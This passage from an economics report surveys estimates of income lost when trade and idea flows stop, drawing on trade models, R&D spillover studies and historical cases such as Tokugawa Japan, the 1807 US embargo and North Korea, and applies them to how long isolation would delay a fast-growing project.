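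Trammell describes a family of models, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in which the main limit on growth is that innovators must recover their costs. Each one needs a patent or trade secret that lasts long enough for this, which means innovations must not follow one another too quickly. Trammell sees signs of the problem among the makers of large language models, who spend heavily on a better model only for customers to switch when a competitor releases an even better one. Still, he thinks Jones's model, in which growth depends on the number of researchers, is closer to the truth.

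Openness gives researchers more to build on, while secrecy can protect the profits that lead firms to hire more of them. Patents offer some of both benefits, but they work badly for a process that a competitor can use unseen inside a factory, because copying is hard to prove. A government that pays for its own research doesn't need those profits, so it has to justify secrecy in some other way.

The lead a laboratory can gain from selective secrecy depends mostly on its share of the world's researchers. In Jones's model, if research grows by 4.5% a year, outsiders are less than three months behind a laboratory with 1% of the world's researchers and at most about 15 years behind one with half of them.

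## How much income is lost when trade stops

The growth models in the previous section deal mainly with lost ideas. A country that closes its border also loses foreign goods. Economists have measured that loss by using trade models, which need only a few current facts about a country, and by studying the rare cases in which a border opened or closed suddenly.

### A formula for the loss

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, give a very short formula. Let s now stand for the share of a country's spending that goes to home goods, and let e be the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly purchases shift between suppliers when relative prices change. If e is 5, a 1% rise in the cost of foreign goods cuts spending on them by about 5% relative to spending on home goods. A country that stops trading loses a fraction of its real income equal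 to

loss = 1 − s^(1/e).

To see where this comes from, suppose that foreign goods become slightly dearer. Let p be their price relative to home goods and W the country's real income. The price rise hurts in proportion to how much the country imports:

d ln W = −(1 − s) × d ln p.

Buyers respond by switching to home goods, and e determines how far they switch:

d ln[(1 − s)/s] = −e × d ln p.

Combining the two equations eliminates the price and gives d ln W = −(1/e) × d ln s. Closing the border completely raises s to 1. Summing the changes in ln W as s rises to 1 shows that the country keeps s^(1/e) of its original income, where s is the value before the border closed.

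| Share of spending on home goods (s) | Loss if e = 10 | Loss if e = 5 | Loss if e = 2 | Loss if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 (roughly the United States) | 0.7% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 7% |
| 0.50 | 7% | 13% | 29% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 21% | 37% | 68% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 60% | 90% | 99% |

When the trade elasticity, e, is 1, the loss equals the share of spending that went to imports. The loss is smaller at higher values of e because people can replace imports more easily with domestic goods. Earlier studies put e between 5 and 10, so "New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?" (Arkolakis et al.) calculates that the United States would lose only 0.7% to 1.4% of its income if trade stopped.

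Models that give quite different reasons for trade produce the same formula. In some, countries specialize in what they do best. In others, trade offers buyers more variety, or lets the most productive firms expand at the expense of the rest. The models share some strong assumptions, including a single factor of production (labour), balanced trade and a constant e. Under those assumptions, two countries with the same s and e lose the same amount, whatever their reasons for trading.

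The bottom row of the table is only suggestive for a unit as small as a firm. Economists estimate e mainly from how trade between countries responds to tariffs and freight costs, and nobody has measured it for a unit that buys 99% of what it uses from outside. *The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2018) points out that demand for imports may be much less elastic near autarky than near free trade. A firm that makes turbines also has no farms, power stations or hospitals to expand, as a country does. With e at 5, the formula predicts that the turbine maker's staff would keep 40% of their income if the firm stopped trading, but they would soon have nothing to eat. The simplest versions of the model also assume that a worker is equally productive however few colleagues there are, which is wrong for anything that needs a large factory.

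### Goods that are hard to replace

A single value of e treats oil, lace and aircraft engines as equally easy to replace. Suppose that a country spends half its money on goods with an e of 10 and half on goods with an e of 1, and makes 90% of each kind at home. If one uses the average e of 5.5, the formula gives a loss of 1.9%. If one treats each half separately, the loss is

1 − 0.9^(0.5/10) × 0.9^(0.5/1),

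or 5.6%. Nearly all of it comes from the goods that are hard to replace, and averaging hides them.

Ossa (2012) made this calculation in *Why Trade Matters After All* for 251 traded industries in the world's largest economies. In the median country, trade made income 55.9% higher than it would have been under autarky, so closing the border would reduce income by 36%. When one average elasticity was used for all industries, the loss was only 14%. About a tenth of the industries accounted for roughly 90% of the gains, measured in logarithms. By the same arithmetic, a country that kept trading in those industries and closed its border to everything else would lose only about 4% of its income.

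Ossa calls such imports critical to the functioning of the economy, but his elasticities don't measure that directly. Lace, ribbons and trimmings have the lowest value, with an e of about 0.5. This means buyers consider one country's lace a poor substitute for another's, but an economy could still manage without lace. In the model, people always spend the same fraction of their income on each industry's products, so they never give up lace and buy buttons instead. This assumption is less plausible for narrower industries. When Ossa grouped the traded industries into 28 broader ones, the median loss fell to 26%.

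Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013) note in *Trade Theory with Numbers* that, if spending shares are fixed, a country that can't make one of the goods at all loses all its real income when trade stops. This is absurd for coffee but less so for fuel or metals, which thousands of other products need. Their 2018 paper cites work by Fally and Sayre that finds much larger losses for countries without varied natural resources. Accounting for resources makes little difference for the United States, which has plenty of its own. Similarly, Levchenko and Zhang found that single-sector formulas understate the gains from trade most for countries whose productivity varies most between sectors, because without trade these countries would have to start making the things they are worst at.

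Intermediate goods, the parts and materials that firms buy from one another, raise the estimates again. If imported steel becomes dearer, so do home-made machines, and then so does everything that those machines make. In a model with one sector, the formula becomes

loss = 1 − s^(1/(e × (1 − m))),

where m is the share of production costs that goes to purchased inputs. With e at 5 and m at a half, the exponent doubles. The American loss rises from 1.4% to 2.9%, and the loss for a unit that makes a tenth of what it uses rises from 37% to 60%.

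Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare worked through these additions one at a time, using trade data for 2008.

| Model | Loss for the United States | Average loss across countries |
|---|---|---|
| One sector | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| Many sectors | 4.4% | 15.3% |
| Many sectors and intermediate goods | 8.3% | about 27% |

The last average rises to 32% if firms have some power over their prices and a larger market supports more varieties. Small countries lose most. Belgium's estimated loss is 7.5% when the calculation uses one sector and 32.7% when it uses many, even before it includes intermediate goods.

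The loss also depends on which countries supply the imports. In one set of estimates that Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare report, the American loss grew from about 1.3% in 1995 to 2.3% in 2011. With a single value of e for all countries, it would have grown only from 1.1% to 1.5%. The difference arose because the United States was buying more from poorer countries, especially China, whose products were harder to replace at home than products from other rich countries.

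These figures are for a complete stop in trade, and a partial stop reduces income far less. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare also calculated what would happen if every country put a 40% tariff on all its imports. The average loss was 2.3% in the model with one sector and 1.4% in the model with many sectors. The many-sector model has the larger loss from autarky but the smaller loss from the tariff, so in that model most of the damage comes from losing the last imports, which people would pay very high prices to keep. A unit that gives up most trade but can still buy a short list of essentials is therefore much better off than one in autarky.

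### Borders that opened or closed suddenly

Japan's rulers closed the country in 1639 and allowed only a little trade with the Dutch and Chinese. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan agreed to a treaty that opened its ports in July 1859, and within seven years it had almost free trade. Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, used this opening to estimate how much more income Japan would have needed in 1851–53, while still closed, to afford what it could have consumed with trade.

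Bernhofen and Brown took the goods that Japan imported and exported in the late 1860s and early 1870s, estimated what the same trade would have been in the early 1850s, and valued it at the prices of the closed economy. Suppose Japan exported silk that would have sold for 100 ryo (the currency of the time) before the opening, and received cloth that would have cost 180 ryo. The gain is at most 80 ryo, because growing more silk takes land and workers away from other uses, and each extra bale costs more to produce than the one before. For all of Japan's trade, this upper limit came to 8 or 9% of GDP.

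In 1971 the economic historian J. Richard Huber suggested a gain of as much as 65%, mainly because some prices changed enormously when the ports opened. Bernhofen and Brown object that a price change has to be weighed against the amount traded, since even a huge fall in the price of woollen cloth does little for a country that buys very little of it.

Bernhofen and Brown (2012) later estimated that if Japan had suspended trade between 1865 and 1876, it would have lost between 6.3 and 7.7% of its productive capacity, which is close to the earlier figure.

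Both estimates cover only static gains. The two economists chose these years partly because Japan had not yet widely adopted foreign production methods, so changes in technology would not distort the result. In the 1850s the Japanese still spun cotton by hand, although new machinery had helped to cut the real price of cotton yarn and cloth elsewhere by three-quarters since the 1780s. Any later gains from adopting that machinery would be in addition to the 8 or 9%.

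The United States is the reverse case, a trading country that closed. In December 1807, at President Thomas Jefferson's request, Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports, hoping to make Britain stop seizing American ships and sailors. The embargo lasted 14 months. In *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, Irwin (2005) found that the domestic prices of the main American exports, such as cotton and flour, fell by about 27%, while import prices rose by about a third.

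Irwin first valued the trade of 1807 at embargo prices, which gave a loss of $46.9 million. He then subtracted $9.2 million for tariff revenue and transfers from abroad, and $4.6 million because producers and consumers could switch to other goods. That left $33.1 million, or 4.9% of gross national product (GNP, a measure similar to GDP). Exports and shipping had earned about 13% of GNP before the embargo.

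Different assumptions about switching give a narrow range of 4.2 to 5.5%, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Irwin's 2001 draft had put the cost at about 8%. American ships already abroad could still bring goods home in the spring and summer of 1808, which reduced the loss. But the embargo was short, which increased the loss because manufacturers had little time to develop replacements for what Britain had supplied.

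Imports for American use came to 12.5% of GNP in 1807, so s was about 0.875. With e at 5, the formula predicts a loss of 2.6%. Irwin found a loss nearly twice as large, even though the embargo did not stop all trade. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare offer a likely reason, which is that workers and equipment take time to move between industries, so the loss is greatest just after trade stops and then shrinks. A project that planned its isolation years ahead could avoid some of this early loss by building replacements and filling warehouses first.

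The blockade of Gaza is a more recent case. In a 2015 paper, Haggay Etkes and Assaf Zimring compared households and firms there between 2007 and 2010 with those in the West Bank, which Israel did not blockade in the same way. They found that Gaza's households became substantially worse off and output per worker fell. Gaza resembles the small, import-dependent units in the lower rows of the first table more than Japan or the United States does. But it also went through a violent change of government just before the blockade and a war in the winter of 2008–09, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of lost trade.

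### When trade carries ideas

All of these estimates hold each country's technology fixed. In several newer models, trade instead affects how quickly good methods spread.

In Francisco Buera and Ezra Oberfield's model, people get new ideas by combining their own with what they learn from the producers who sell to them. Buying from better producers teaches a country better methods, so a country that closes its border loses both foreign goods and the chance to learn from their producers. In Jesse Perla, Christopher Tonetti and Michael Waugh's model, ideas spread only between domestic firms. Trade raises the profits of the best firms, which can export, and lowers those of the worst, which face foreign competition. Weak firms then have more to gain from copying strong ones, so they do it sooner.

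In Thomas Sampson's model, new firms learn from those already in business. Trade drives out the least productive firms, so newcomers learn from a better group and push out the next weakest when they enter. This process repeats, making growth permanently faster. When Sampson fitted the model to the American economy, this effect roughly tripled the gains from trade. Tripling the simplest estimate of the American loss from ending trade would raise it from 1.4% to about 4%, which is still modest.

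Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare are cautious about such results. In theory, trade can also slow growth, for instance by moving a country into industries where there is less to learn. They describe the evidence on whether trade makes innovation cheaper as meagre and contradictory. They are more confident about trade's effect on investment, because countries import much of their machinery. In one study they cite, a 20% fall in the cost of international trade raised welfare 23% more when the model allowed for the extra capital people would build up.

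In a 2022 World Trade Organization working paper, Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers used a model in which ideas spread between countries to study a world split into an eastern and a western bloc. Each bloc still trades within itself, so the split is much milder than autarky. In the model, the worst-hit regions lost as much as 12% of their income. Poorer regions lost the most because they were cut off from the rich countries whose methods they had been learning. The losses were much smaller when Góes and Bekkers removed the spread of ideas from the model.

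### How long static losses could delay a fast-growing project

By the catch-up formula in the first section, a one-time loss of income delays a project with a growth advantage of d by

ln(1/(1 − loss)) / d.

| Income lost at once | Delay with a 30-point growth advantage | Delay with a 3-point growth advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 18 days | 6 months |
| 8.3% | 3.5 months | 3 years |
| 37% | 1.5 years | 15 years |
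| 60% | 3 years | 31 years |
| 90% | 8 years | 77 years |

If the 100-billion-dollar project with a 30-point advantage lost 90% of its income as soon as it stopped trading, it would take about 32 years to catch up instead of about 24. No country in any of these studies comes near a loss of that size, which supports the earlier conclusion that static losses alone could hardly stop a project that keeps growing that much faster.

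It is less certain that the project can keep growing, because a large enough drop in income is likely to slow growth too. Suppose the project had an income of 100 billion dollars and spent 20 billion of it on research. After losing 90% of its income, it has 10 billion left for everything, including making its own laboratory equipment. In the version of Rivera-Batiz and Romer's model in which research uses machines, losing foreign machines directly lowers the growth rate.

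The table also leaves out a loss of 100%, for which the delay is infinite. A project would lose all its income if it couldn't make, replace or stockpile some input that all its other work required. A large country with varied resources has few such inputs, but a single firm has many, including food.

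## Statistical studies of trade, foreign research and growth

The estimates so far come mostly from models, which depend on assumptions about how goods and ideas cross borders. Economists have also compared the actual records of many countries, some to study how much a country's productivity depends on research done abroad, and others to study whether countries that trade more grow faster.

### Productivity and foreign research

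When a Danish factory buys a German machine, it benefits from the research that went into designing it. If this benefit is large, countries that import mainly from partners that do a lot of research should be more productive. Coe and Helpman (1993), in *International R&D Spillovers*, tested this with data from 1971 to 1990 for Israel and 21 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

They first added up each country's past business spending on research to get its home research stock. They then gave each country a foreign research stock, which is the average of its trading partners' stocks, weighted by how much it imports from each. In 1990, for example, Canada supplied 30% of American imports and only 1% of German imports, so Canadian research counts for far more in the American average. Finally, they estimated the equation

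ln A = constant + h × ln(home research) + f × ln(foreign research),

where A is productivity and each country has its own constant. If f is 0.12, a country whose foreign research stock is 10% larger has productivity about 1.2% higher.

For the seven largest economies, the estimated effect of domestic research (h) was about 0.23 and that of foreign research (f) was about 0.06. For the smaller ones, h was only 0.08 and f was 0.12. Foreign research therefore supplied about a fifth of the combined effect in the large countries and three-fifths in the small ones. Part of this difference comes from the method, because this version of the equation makes f proportional to a country's imports relative to GDP, which are higher in small countries. Coe and Helpman also estimated that trading partners received about a quarter of the worldwide benefits of research in the seven largest economies.

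Keller (1996), in *Are International R&D Spillovers Trade-related?*, repeated the calculation with imaginary trade. He randomly assigned each country's imports to its partners and estimated the equation again, repeating this 1,000 times. In the simplest version, real trade gave an f of 0.09 and accounted for 63% of the variation in productivity, while the random patterns gave an average f of 0.16 and accounted for 70%. In a related test, one random pattern had Canada buying more from Portugal than from the United States, yet the estimated effect of foreign research was the same as with real trade. Keller concluded that no strong evidence showed trade carried the benefits of research, but he did not claim to have ruled it out.

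Coe and Hoffmaister (1999), in *Are There International R&D Spillovers Among Randomly Matched Trade Partners?*, replied that Keller's weights were hardly random. If someone draws 21 numbers between 0 and 1 and scales them to add up to 1, few are much above a tenth. Every country's foreign research stock is then close to a simple average of the other countries' research stocks. When they drew random weights in other ways, the effect of foreign research vanished.

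This reply supports the claim that countries benefit from research done elsewhere, but it doesn't show that they benefit mainly through imports. If a plain average works as well as real import shares, a country may be learning from all countries, including those it buys little from. Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister (2008), in *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions*, tested this again with data on 24 countries up to 2004. The import-weighted stock of foreign research and the plain average fitted equally well when used separately. When both were in the equation, only the import-weighted stock kept a positive effect. This is slight evidence that the benefit comes through imports, because the two measures move so closely together that their effects can barely be separated.

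A harder problem is that almost every country in these samples became more productive and did more research over the same decades, so the two would have risen together even if they were unrelated. Keller (2004) notes in *International Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the field, that allowing for a general upward trend cut Coe and Helpman's foreign effect by about 60%. In the 2008 data, adding average years of schooling reduced f from about 0.21 to 0.12. Some of the gains attributed to foreign research therefore probably had other causes, but a sizeable effect remains in most versions of the equations.

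### How much of a country's growth comes from abroad

Inventors have little reason to pay for a patent in another country unless someone there might use the invention, so the patents that French inventors take out in Japan are a clue to how much technology flows from France to Japan. In *International technology diffusion*, Eaton and Kortum (1999) combined such records with data on productivity and research in the five leading research economies. They estimated that research done abroad is about two-thirds as potent as research done at home, and that the United States and Japan together drove at least two-thirds of growth in each of the five countries.

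The table gives the share of each country's productivity growth that came from its own research. The first estimates are from Eaton and Kortum's 1994 draft, *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion*, and the second are later ones collected in Keller's survey. The last column is a rough calculation, based on the later estimates, of how much each country would lose by closing its border to ideas. It assumes that productivity grows by 2% a year with the border open, and that a closed country keeps only the share of that growth that came from its own research.

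| Country | Home share, 1994 draft | Home share, later estimates | Productivity after 50 closed years, compared with staying open |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | about 60% | 67% |
| Japan | 65% | about 35% | 53% |
| Germany | 38% | 11–16% | 41–44% |
| France | 22% | 11–16% | 41–44% |
| United Kingdom | 30% | 11% | 41% |
| Netherlands | no estimate | 4.7% | 39% |

Between the two sets of estimates, the share of growth that comes from a country's own research falls by almost half for Japan and by nearly two-thirds for Britain, although the same two economists used the same general method for both. Only the American figure is stable. In both sets, though, the two largest economies get far more of their growth from their own research than the others do.

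Keller concludes that foreign technology accounts for 90% or more of productivity growth in most countries. Direct evidence supports this for rich countries, where nine economies smaller than Britain owed only about 10% of their growth to their own research. Poor countries had almost no comparable research data, so Keller inferred their foreign shares from how that share changes with size among rich countries. The 90% figure is therefore an extrapolation for most of the world, though a plausible one, because the seven largest industrial economies did about 84% of the world's research in 1995.

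Foreign research accounts for a smaller share of growth in the largest research economies mainly because they have less to learn from outside. A country that did half of the world's research could find only the other half abroad, while one that did 1% could find 99% abroad. The share of growth that comes from home research is also smaller in smaller countries, but it does not fall quite in proportion to their size, because ideas travel more easily within borders than across them. The Netherlands had 2.2% of the combined output of the eight countries that Keller compared, but got 4.7% of its growth from its own research. The figures for the United States were 48% and 60%. A province or a firm would have a smaller home share than the Netherlands, so it would lose nearly all its growth at first if it were cut off from outside research.

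A closed country would probably do somewhat better than the last column of the table suggests, because its researchers would still have easier problems to solve, as in Jones's growth model. But the table doesn't include the loss of one benefit of home research, which is that it helps people understand and adapt foreign ideas. Rachel Griffith, Stephen Redding and John Van Reenen found that, in 12 rich countries, industries behind the world leader caught up faster if they did more research themselves.

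In their draft, Eaton and Kortum used the model to see what would happen if almost no ideas passed between the United States and the other four countries. Long-run growth fell only from 3.6% to 3.3% a year, but the other four became 10 to 17 times as productive as the United States. The gap stopped widening only because the United States was by then so far behind that very few foreign ideas were enough to keep it growing at the same rate as the others. At one percentage point a year, the gap would take nearly three centuries to become that large. The draft probably exaggerates the American loss, since it shows Germany and Japan contributing more to growth than the United States, a ranking that does not appear in the published version. Even so, the experiment suggests that the largest research economy could keep growing in isolation and still end up very poor compared with the others.

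### How ideas cross borders

Foreign ideas reach open countries with a delay. At the average rate in Eaton and Kortum's published model, an invention takes about 11 years to reach another of the five countries. Keller found in a 2002 study that the benefit of foreign research fell by half with every 1,200 kilometres of distance. Taken literally, this would mean Australia gains almost nothing from research in America, Europe or Japan, which is hard to believe of such a rich country. The effect of distance also weakened between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. In semiconductors, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that American firms learned as much from foreign firms' production experience as from one another's. In most fields, though, even open countries seem to draw on only part of what the world knows.

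Ideas can cross borders in goods, in people's heads or on paper. Eaton (1999), in *Technology and the Global Economy*, reports that trade barriers were too high for goods to be the main way ideas spread, except in small countries close to the source of an invention. Most of the benefit of foreign inventions came from the ideas themselves. If that is right, a country that stopped importing machines but continued to read foreign patents and hire foreign engineers would keep most of that benefit.

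Foreign companies also bring technology. Keller and Stephen Yeaple estimated that investment by foreign-owned firms in the United States accounted for about 11% of productivity growth in manufacturing there, with the largest benefits in high-technology industries. Two British studies found much smaller effects. There is less evidence that firms learn by exporting. In Colombia, Mexico and Morocco, exporting firms were more productive than others, but they had generally been more productive already when they began to export.

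Transferring a technology costs money even when its owner is willing to share it. In the 1970s David Teece studied companies moving their own technology to foreign subsidiaries and found that the transfer made up almost 20% of the total project cost. Someone had to go and teach the new staff what the blueprints left out, and a country that keeps out foreign specialists gives up this help.

### Comparing open and closed countries

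Opening to trade speeds up growth in some of the models in the earlier sections but not in others. *Technology, Trade, and Growth* (Eaton and Kortum 2001) gives another reason to doubt that it does. Trade gives a successful inventor more customers but also makes success harder, because the invention has to beat foreign products too. In the paper's basic model, these effects cancel out exactly.

Sachs and Warner (1995), in *Economic Reform and the Process of Global Integration*, compared countries directly. They counted a country as closed if it met any one of five conditions:

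- tariffs that averaged 40% or more
- quotas and similar barriers on at least 40% of imports
- a black-market exchange rate at least 20% below the official one
- a socialist economy
- a state monopoly on major exports

In the 1970s and 1980s, income per person grew by about 4.5% a year in open developing countries and 0.7% in closed ones. At those rates, income per person after 20 years would be 2.4 times its starting level in an open country, but only 15% higher in a closed one.

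Rodríguez and Rodrik (2001), in *Trade Policy and Economic Growth*, found that nearly all of this measure's power to predict growth came from the black-market exchange rate and the export monopolies. The data on export monopolies covered only African countries, so that condition mostly separated sub-Saharan Africa from everywhere else. A large black-market premium usually goes with high inflation, debt and corruption, which can hold back growth whatever the trade policy. Tariffs and quotas, the most direct measures of trade policy, had little connection with growth.

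In a later article, Rodríguez recalled that the four most cited papers on openness and growth published after 1992 had all claimed to find a positive link. He and Rodrik had argued that none of them showed that lower trade barriers caused faster growth. But they also knew of no good evidence that trade barriers had generally helped growth since 1945.

### Using geography to separate cause from effect

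Rich countries may trade more because they are rich, since they can afford better ports and more foreign goods. To separate the effect of trade on income from the effect of income on trade, Jeffrey Frankel and David Romer (not the Paul Romer of the growth models) used geography in a 1999 paper. Belgium is closer to large markets than New Zealand is, and income did not determine either country's location. Frankel and Romer predicted the trade of 150 countries in 1985 from their size, their borders and their distance from one another, and compared the predictions with income. They estimated that a country whose combined exports and imports were one percentage point higher as a share of GDP had about 2% more income per person, although the margin of error was almost as large as the estimate.

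Rodríguez and Rodrik pointed out that geography can affect income in ways besides through trade. Countries close to large markets tend to be far from the equator, where there is less malaria and where European settlers set up different institutions. When they added distance from the equator to the equation, the effect of trade was no longer distinguishable from zero.

James Feyrer compared each country with itself over time, so fixed features such as latitude could not explain his result. He used the changes in effective distance between countries as air freight became cheaper after 1960. Germany and Japan are much closer by air than by sea, while Western Europe and the eastern United States are about equally close either way, so cheaper air freight could increase trade more between Germany and Japan. Feyrer found that 10% more trade raised income by about 5%.

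Feyrer also studied the closure of the Suez Canal, which began during the war of June 1967 and lasted eight years. Ships between London and Mumbai had to go round Africa, which made the voyage about 70% longer. Countries that had relied on the canal lost trade, and for every 10% they lost, their income fell by around 2%. The closure lengthened journeys for freight but not for airline passengers or letters, so this smaller figure is a better measure of how trade in goods alone affects income. Planes also carry engineers, managers and students, which may be why the first estimate is higher. The Suez estimate may also be lower because the closure was temporary and some effects of trade take longer than eight years to appear.

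### What happened when countries reformed

Comparing a country's growth before and after a change of policy also holds its fixed features constant. Romain Wacziarg and Karen Horn Welch updated Sachs and Warner's classification and worked out when each country had opened to trade. Between 1950 and 1998, growth was about 1.5 percentage points a year higher after a country opened than before, and investment also rose. But in the 1990s, countries classified as open no longer grew faster than those classified as closed, which still included China and India, both growing quickly.

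The 1.5 points are an average over very different outcomes, and in many countries growth did not rise at all. Some of the improvement would probably have happened without any change in trade policy. Governments often open up to trade during a crisis, when growth is unusually low, and bring down inflation or sell state companies in the same few years.

Irwin, who estimated the cost of the 1807 embargo, reviewed this later work in *Does Trade Reform Promote Economic Growth* (2020). He covered comparisons of growth within countries, studies of how cheaper imports affect firms, and a newer method that compares each reforming country with a mixture of unreformed ones. If a mixture closely matches Indonesia's income before it opened to trade, for instance, the mixture's later income estimates what Indonesia's would have been had it stayed closed. Andreas Billmeier and Tommaso Nannicini used this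 method and found gains in most regions, but no clear effect from reforms in the 1990s, many of which were in Africa. Irwin concludes that trade reform has raised growth on average, with large differences between countries.

Growth seems to depend partly on which trade barriers a country removes. Antoni Estevadeordal and Alan Taylor found that countries that cut their tariffs on machinery and parts grew about one percentage point a year faster than countries that did not. They found that cutting tariffs on consumer goods had less effect. This fits the version of Rivera-Batiz and Romer's model in which laboratories and factories depend on foreign equipment.

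### Protection that helped and trade that did not

According to the infant-industry argument for protection, a new industry may be unable to compete with an established foreign one at first but able to after some years of practice. If the argument is right, cutting off some imports can make a country more productive.

In a 2018 study, Réka Juhász examined cotton spinning in Napoleon's empire. Britain had mechanized spinning first and sold yarn more cheaply than anyone in France could. In 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the continent. British yarn became far harder to get in northern France, but smugglers shifted to routes through southern Europe, so the south remained about as exposed to British competition as before. Mechanized spinning then grew more in the better-protected regions, which kept their lead for decades after the war. These regions also had higher industrial output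 per person until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

This is strong evidence that temporary protection can build a lasting industry. It is weaker evidence about isolation, because French spinners were shielded from British competition but still imported raw cotton and already had British machine designs. Juhász also compared regions within France, so her results don't show whether the country as a whole gained. Cotton was more expensive throughout France during the blockade.

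*The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, a 2023 review by Juhász, Nathan Lane and Rodrik, finds more favorable results for government support of chosen industries in recent studies than in older ones. Such support often consists of subsidies or help with exporting, so its success doesn't mean that a country would benefit from ending trade.

Luigi Pascali's 2017 study of steamships is a different kind of counterexample. Sailing ships had to follow the winds, often far from the shortest route, while steamships could go more directly. This shortened some journeys far more than others, so it encouraged trade much more in some countries than in others. Pascali found that the steamship greatly increased trade but made only a small number of countries richer. Those countries tended to have institutions that limited what their rulers could do. He concluded that the growth of trade was the main reason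 the gap between rich countries and the rest widened between 1850 and 1900.

Pascali's result fits the theory that trade can move a country into work that offers little to learn. It is evidence against the claim that more trade always brings faster growth. It offers less support for isolation, since the countries that pulled ahead also traded heavily.

### From less trade to none

None of these samples includes a country in complete autarky. "Closed" usually means a country had high tariffs or a distorted exchange rate, and such a country might still trade a great deal. China, which Wacziarg and Welch still counted as closed in 2000, was by then one of the world's largest exporters.

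Extending the estimates to a complete halt in trade gives strange results. By Feyrer's air-freight estimate, a country that loses half its trade loses 29% of its income, and one that loses 99% loses 90%. With no trade at all, the same formula gives an income of zero. Frankel and Romer's estimate implies that a country whose exports and imports come to 60% of GDP would lose about 70% of its income in autarky. That is more than twice the largest average loss from the trade models in the previous section. The difference could arise because trade also brings in ideas, or because the estimates mistakenly include some other advantage of well-located countries.

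The growth figures are easier to apply to the catch-up formula in the first section. Suppose isolation lowers a project's annual growth by the 1.5 percentage points that Wacziarg and Welch attribute to opening up. A project that starts with $100 billion of output and a 3-point growth advantage would then need about 477 years to match the rest of the world, instead of 238. With a 30-point advantage, it would need 25 years instead of 24. But the 1.5-point figure comes from comparing countries that all traded, so it may be far too low for a project that trades with nobody. The smallest country in any of the research samples is Iceland, which had nearly 300,000 people in 2004, and none of the samples includes a firm or laboratory that tried to operate without suppliers.

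The statistics also provide little evidence about a country that uses everyone else's ideas and hides its own. The closest figure is Coe and Helpman's estimate that trading partners received a quarter of the benefits of research in the seven largest economies. If those economies had kept all their research to themselves, their partners would have lost that quarter, but the seven would not have gained it.

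## Growth records of countries that closed themselves off

Many of the countries that Sachs and Warner counted as closed still traded a good deal. A few governments went much further and kept out most foreign goods, people or ideas for decades. None stopped trade completely, but they came closer to autarky than any country in the statistical samples.

### Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns

The Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, governed Japan from 1603 to 1868. In the 1630s they forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese, whose missionaries they distrusted. From 1641 the only Europeans they admitted were Dutch traders, who had to live on Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. Chinese merchants also came to Nagasaki, and Japan traded a little with Korea and the Ryukyu Islands through two western domains. In 1715 the government, worried about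 how much copper and silver was leaving the country, limited trade at Nagasaki to two Dutch and thirty Chinese ships a year.

Ideas entered Japan more easily than goods, at least in the second half of the period. An early ban on Christian writings had also kept out much European science, because Jesuits in China had written many of the available books. In 1720 the shogun Yoshimune relaxed the ban for books on other subjects. Some Japanese scholars then learned Dutch, and in 1774 a group of physicians published a translation of a Dutch anatomy text after checking its drawings against a dissected body. But nearly all European knowledge still came through a small number of interpreters and doctors.

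In *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874*, Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues (2018) estimated Japan's farm output from records of harvests and land, and its manufacturing and services from town sizes and population density. By their figures, Japan's output per head was 62% of Britain's in 1600 and 30% in 1846. Their margin of error for Japan is about 10% either way, far too small to account for the relative decline.

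| Period | Yearly growth of output per head, Japan | The same, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1721 | 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 1721–1804 | 0.25% | 0.31% |
| 1804–1846 | 0.21% | 0.87% |
| 1846–1874 | 0.40% | 1.20% |

Japan did worse in the first century or so after it closed than it did later. Its total output rose by 86% in that first period, but its population grew from 17 to 31 million, so output per head hardly changed. During most of the eighteenth century Japan almost kept pace with Britain. The gap widened fastest after 1804, when British industry was adopting steam power and Japanese industry was not. This fits the idea that a closed country loses only the growth that foreign ideas would have supplied, since those ideas would have added much less growth in 1750 than in 1840.

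Britain is also an unusually high standard for comparison. Between 1600 and about 1850, output per head rose by 35% in Japan, 31% in both Spain and the Netherlands, and 7% in Italy. It fell by 31% in China and 18% in India. Japan grew about as fast as some European countries that traded all over the world, though the Dutch were already nearly three times as rich as the Japanese in 1600. Trade did not guarantee growth in India either, although India was also losing its independence to a British company during this period.

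Japan was already falling behind Britain before it closed. Its output per head fell from 81% of Britain's in 1280 to 54% in 1450. During that period, the Black Death killed more than half of Britain's people and left the survivors with more land each, but it never reached Japan.

Bassino and colleagues think the reopening of the ports in the 1850s most likely explains Japan's faster growth after 1846. The government that replaced the shoguns in 1868 also reformed taxes, schools and the law, so Japan's later success doesn't measure the effect of trade alone.

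### The two Koreas

The United States and the Soviet Union divided Korea in 1945. The North got most of the heavy industry and electric power, and the South got most of the good farmland. After the war of 1950–53, North Korea's government adopted a doctrine of self-reliance, while the South began to promote exports in the 1960s. Most rough estimates put income per head in the two countries at about the same level around 1970. North Korea has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*.

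By 1990, when the Soviet Union was still supplying North Korea with oil and machinery on easy terms, South Korea was more than five times as rich as the North. In 1991 Moscow began to demand payment in hard currency. North Korea could not pay, and it soon ran short of fuel, fertilizer and spare parts. The Bank of Korea, the South's central bank, estimates that the North's output fell every year from 1990 to 1998, by about 30% in all. A famine in the middle of the decade killed at least several hundred thousand people. Floods made the famine worse, but the country had clearly depended on trade far more than its doctrine implied. The fall in output was close to the 27% average loss from autarky in Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's model with many sectors and intermediate goods, even though North Korea was still trading with China.

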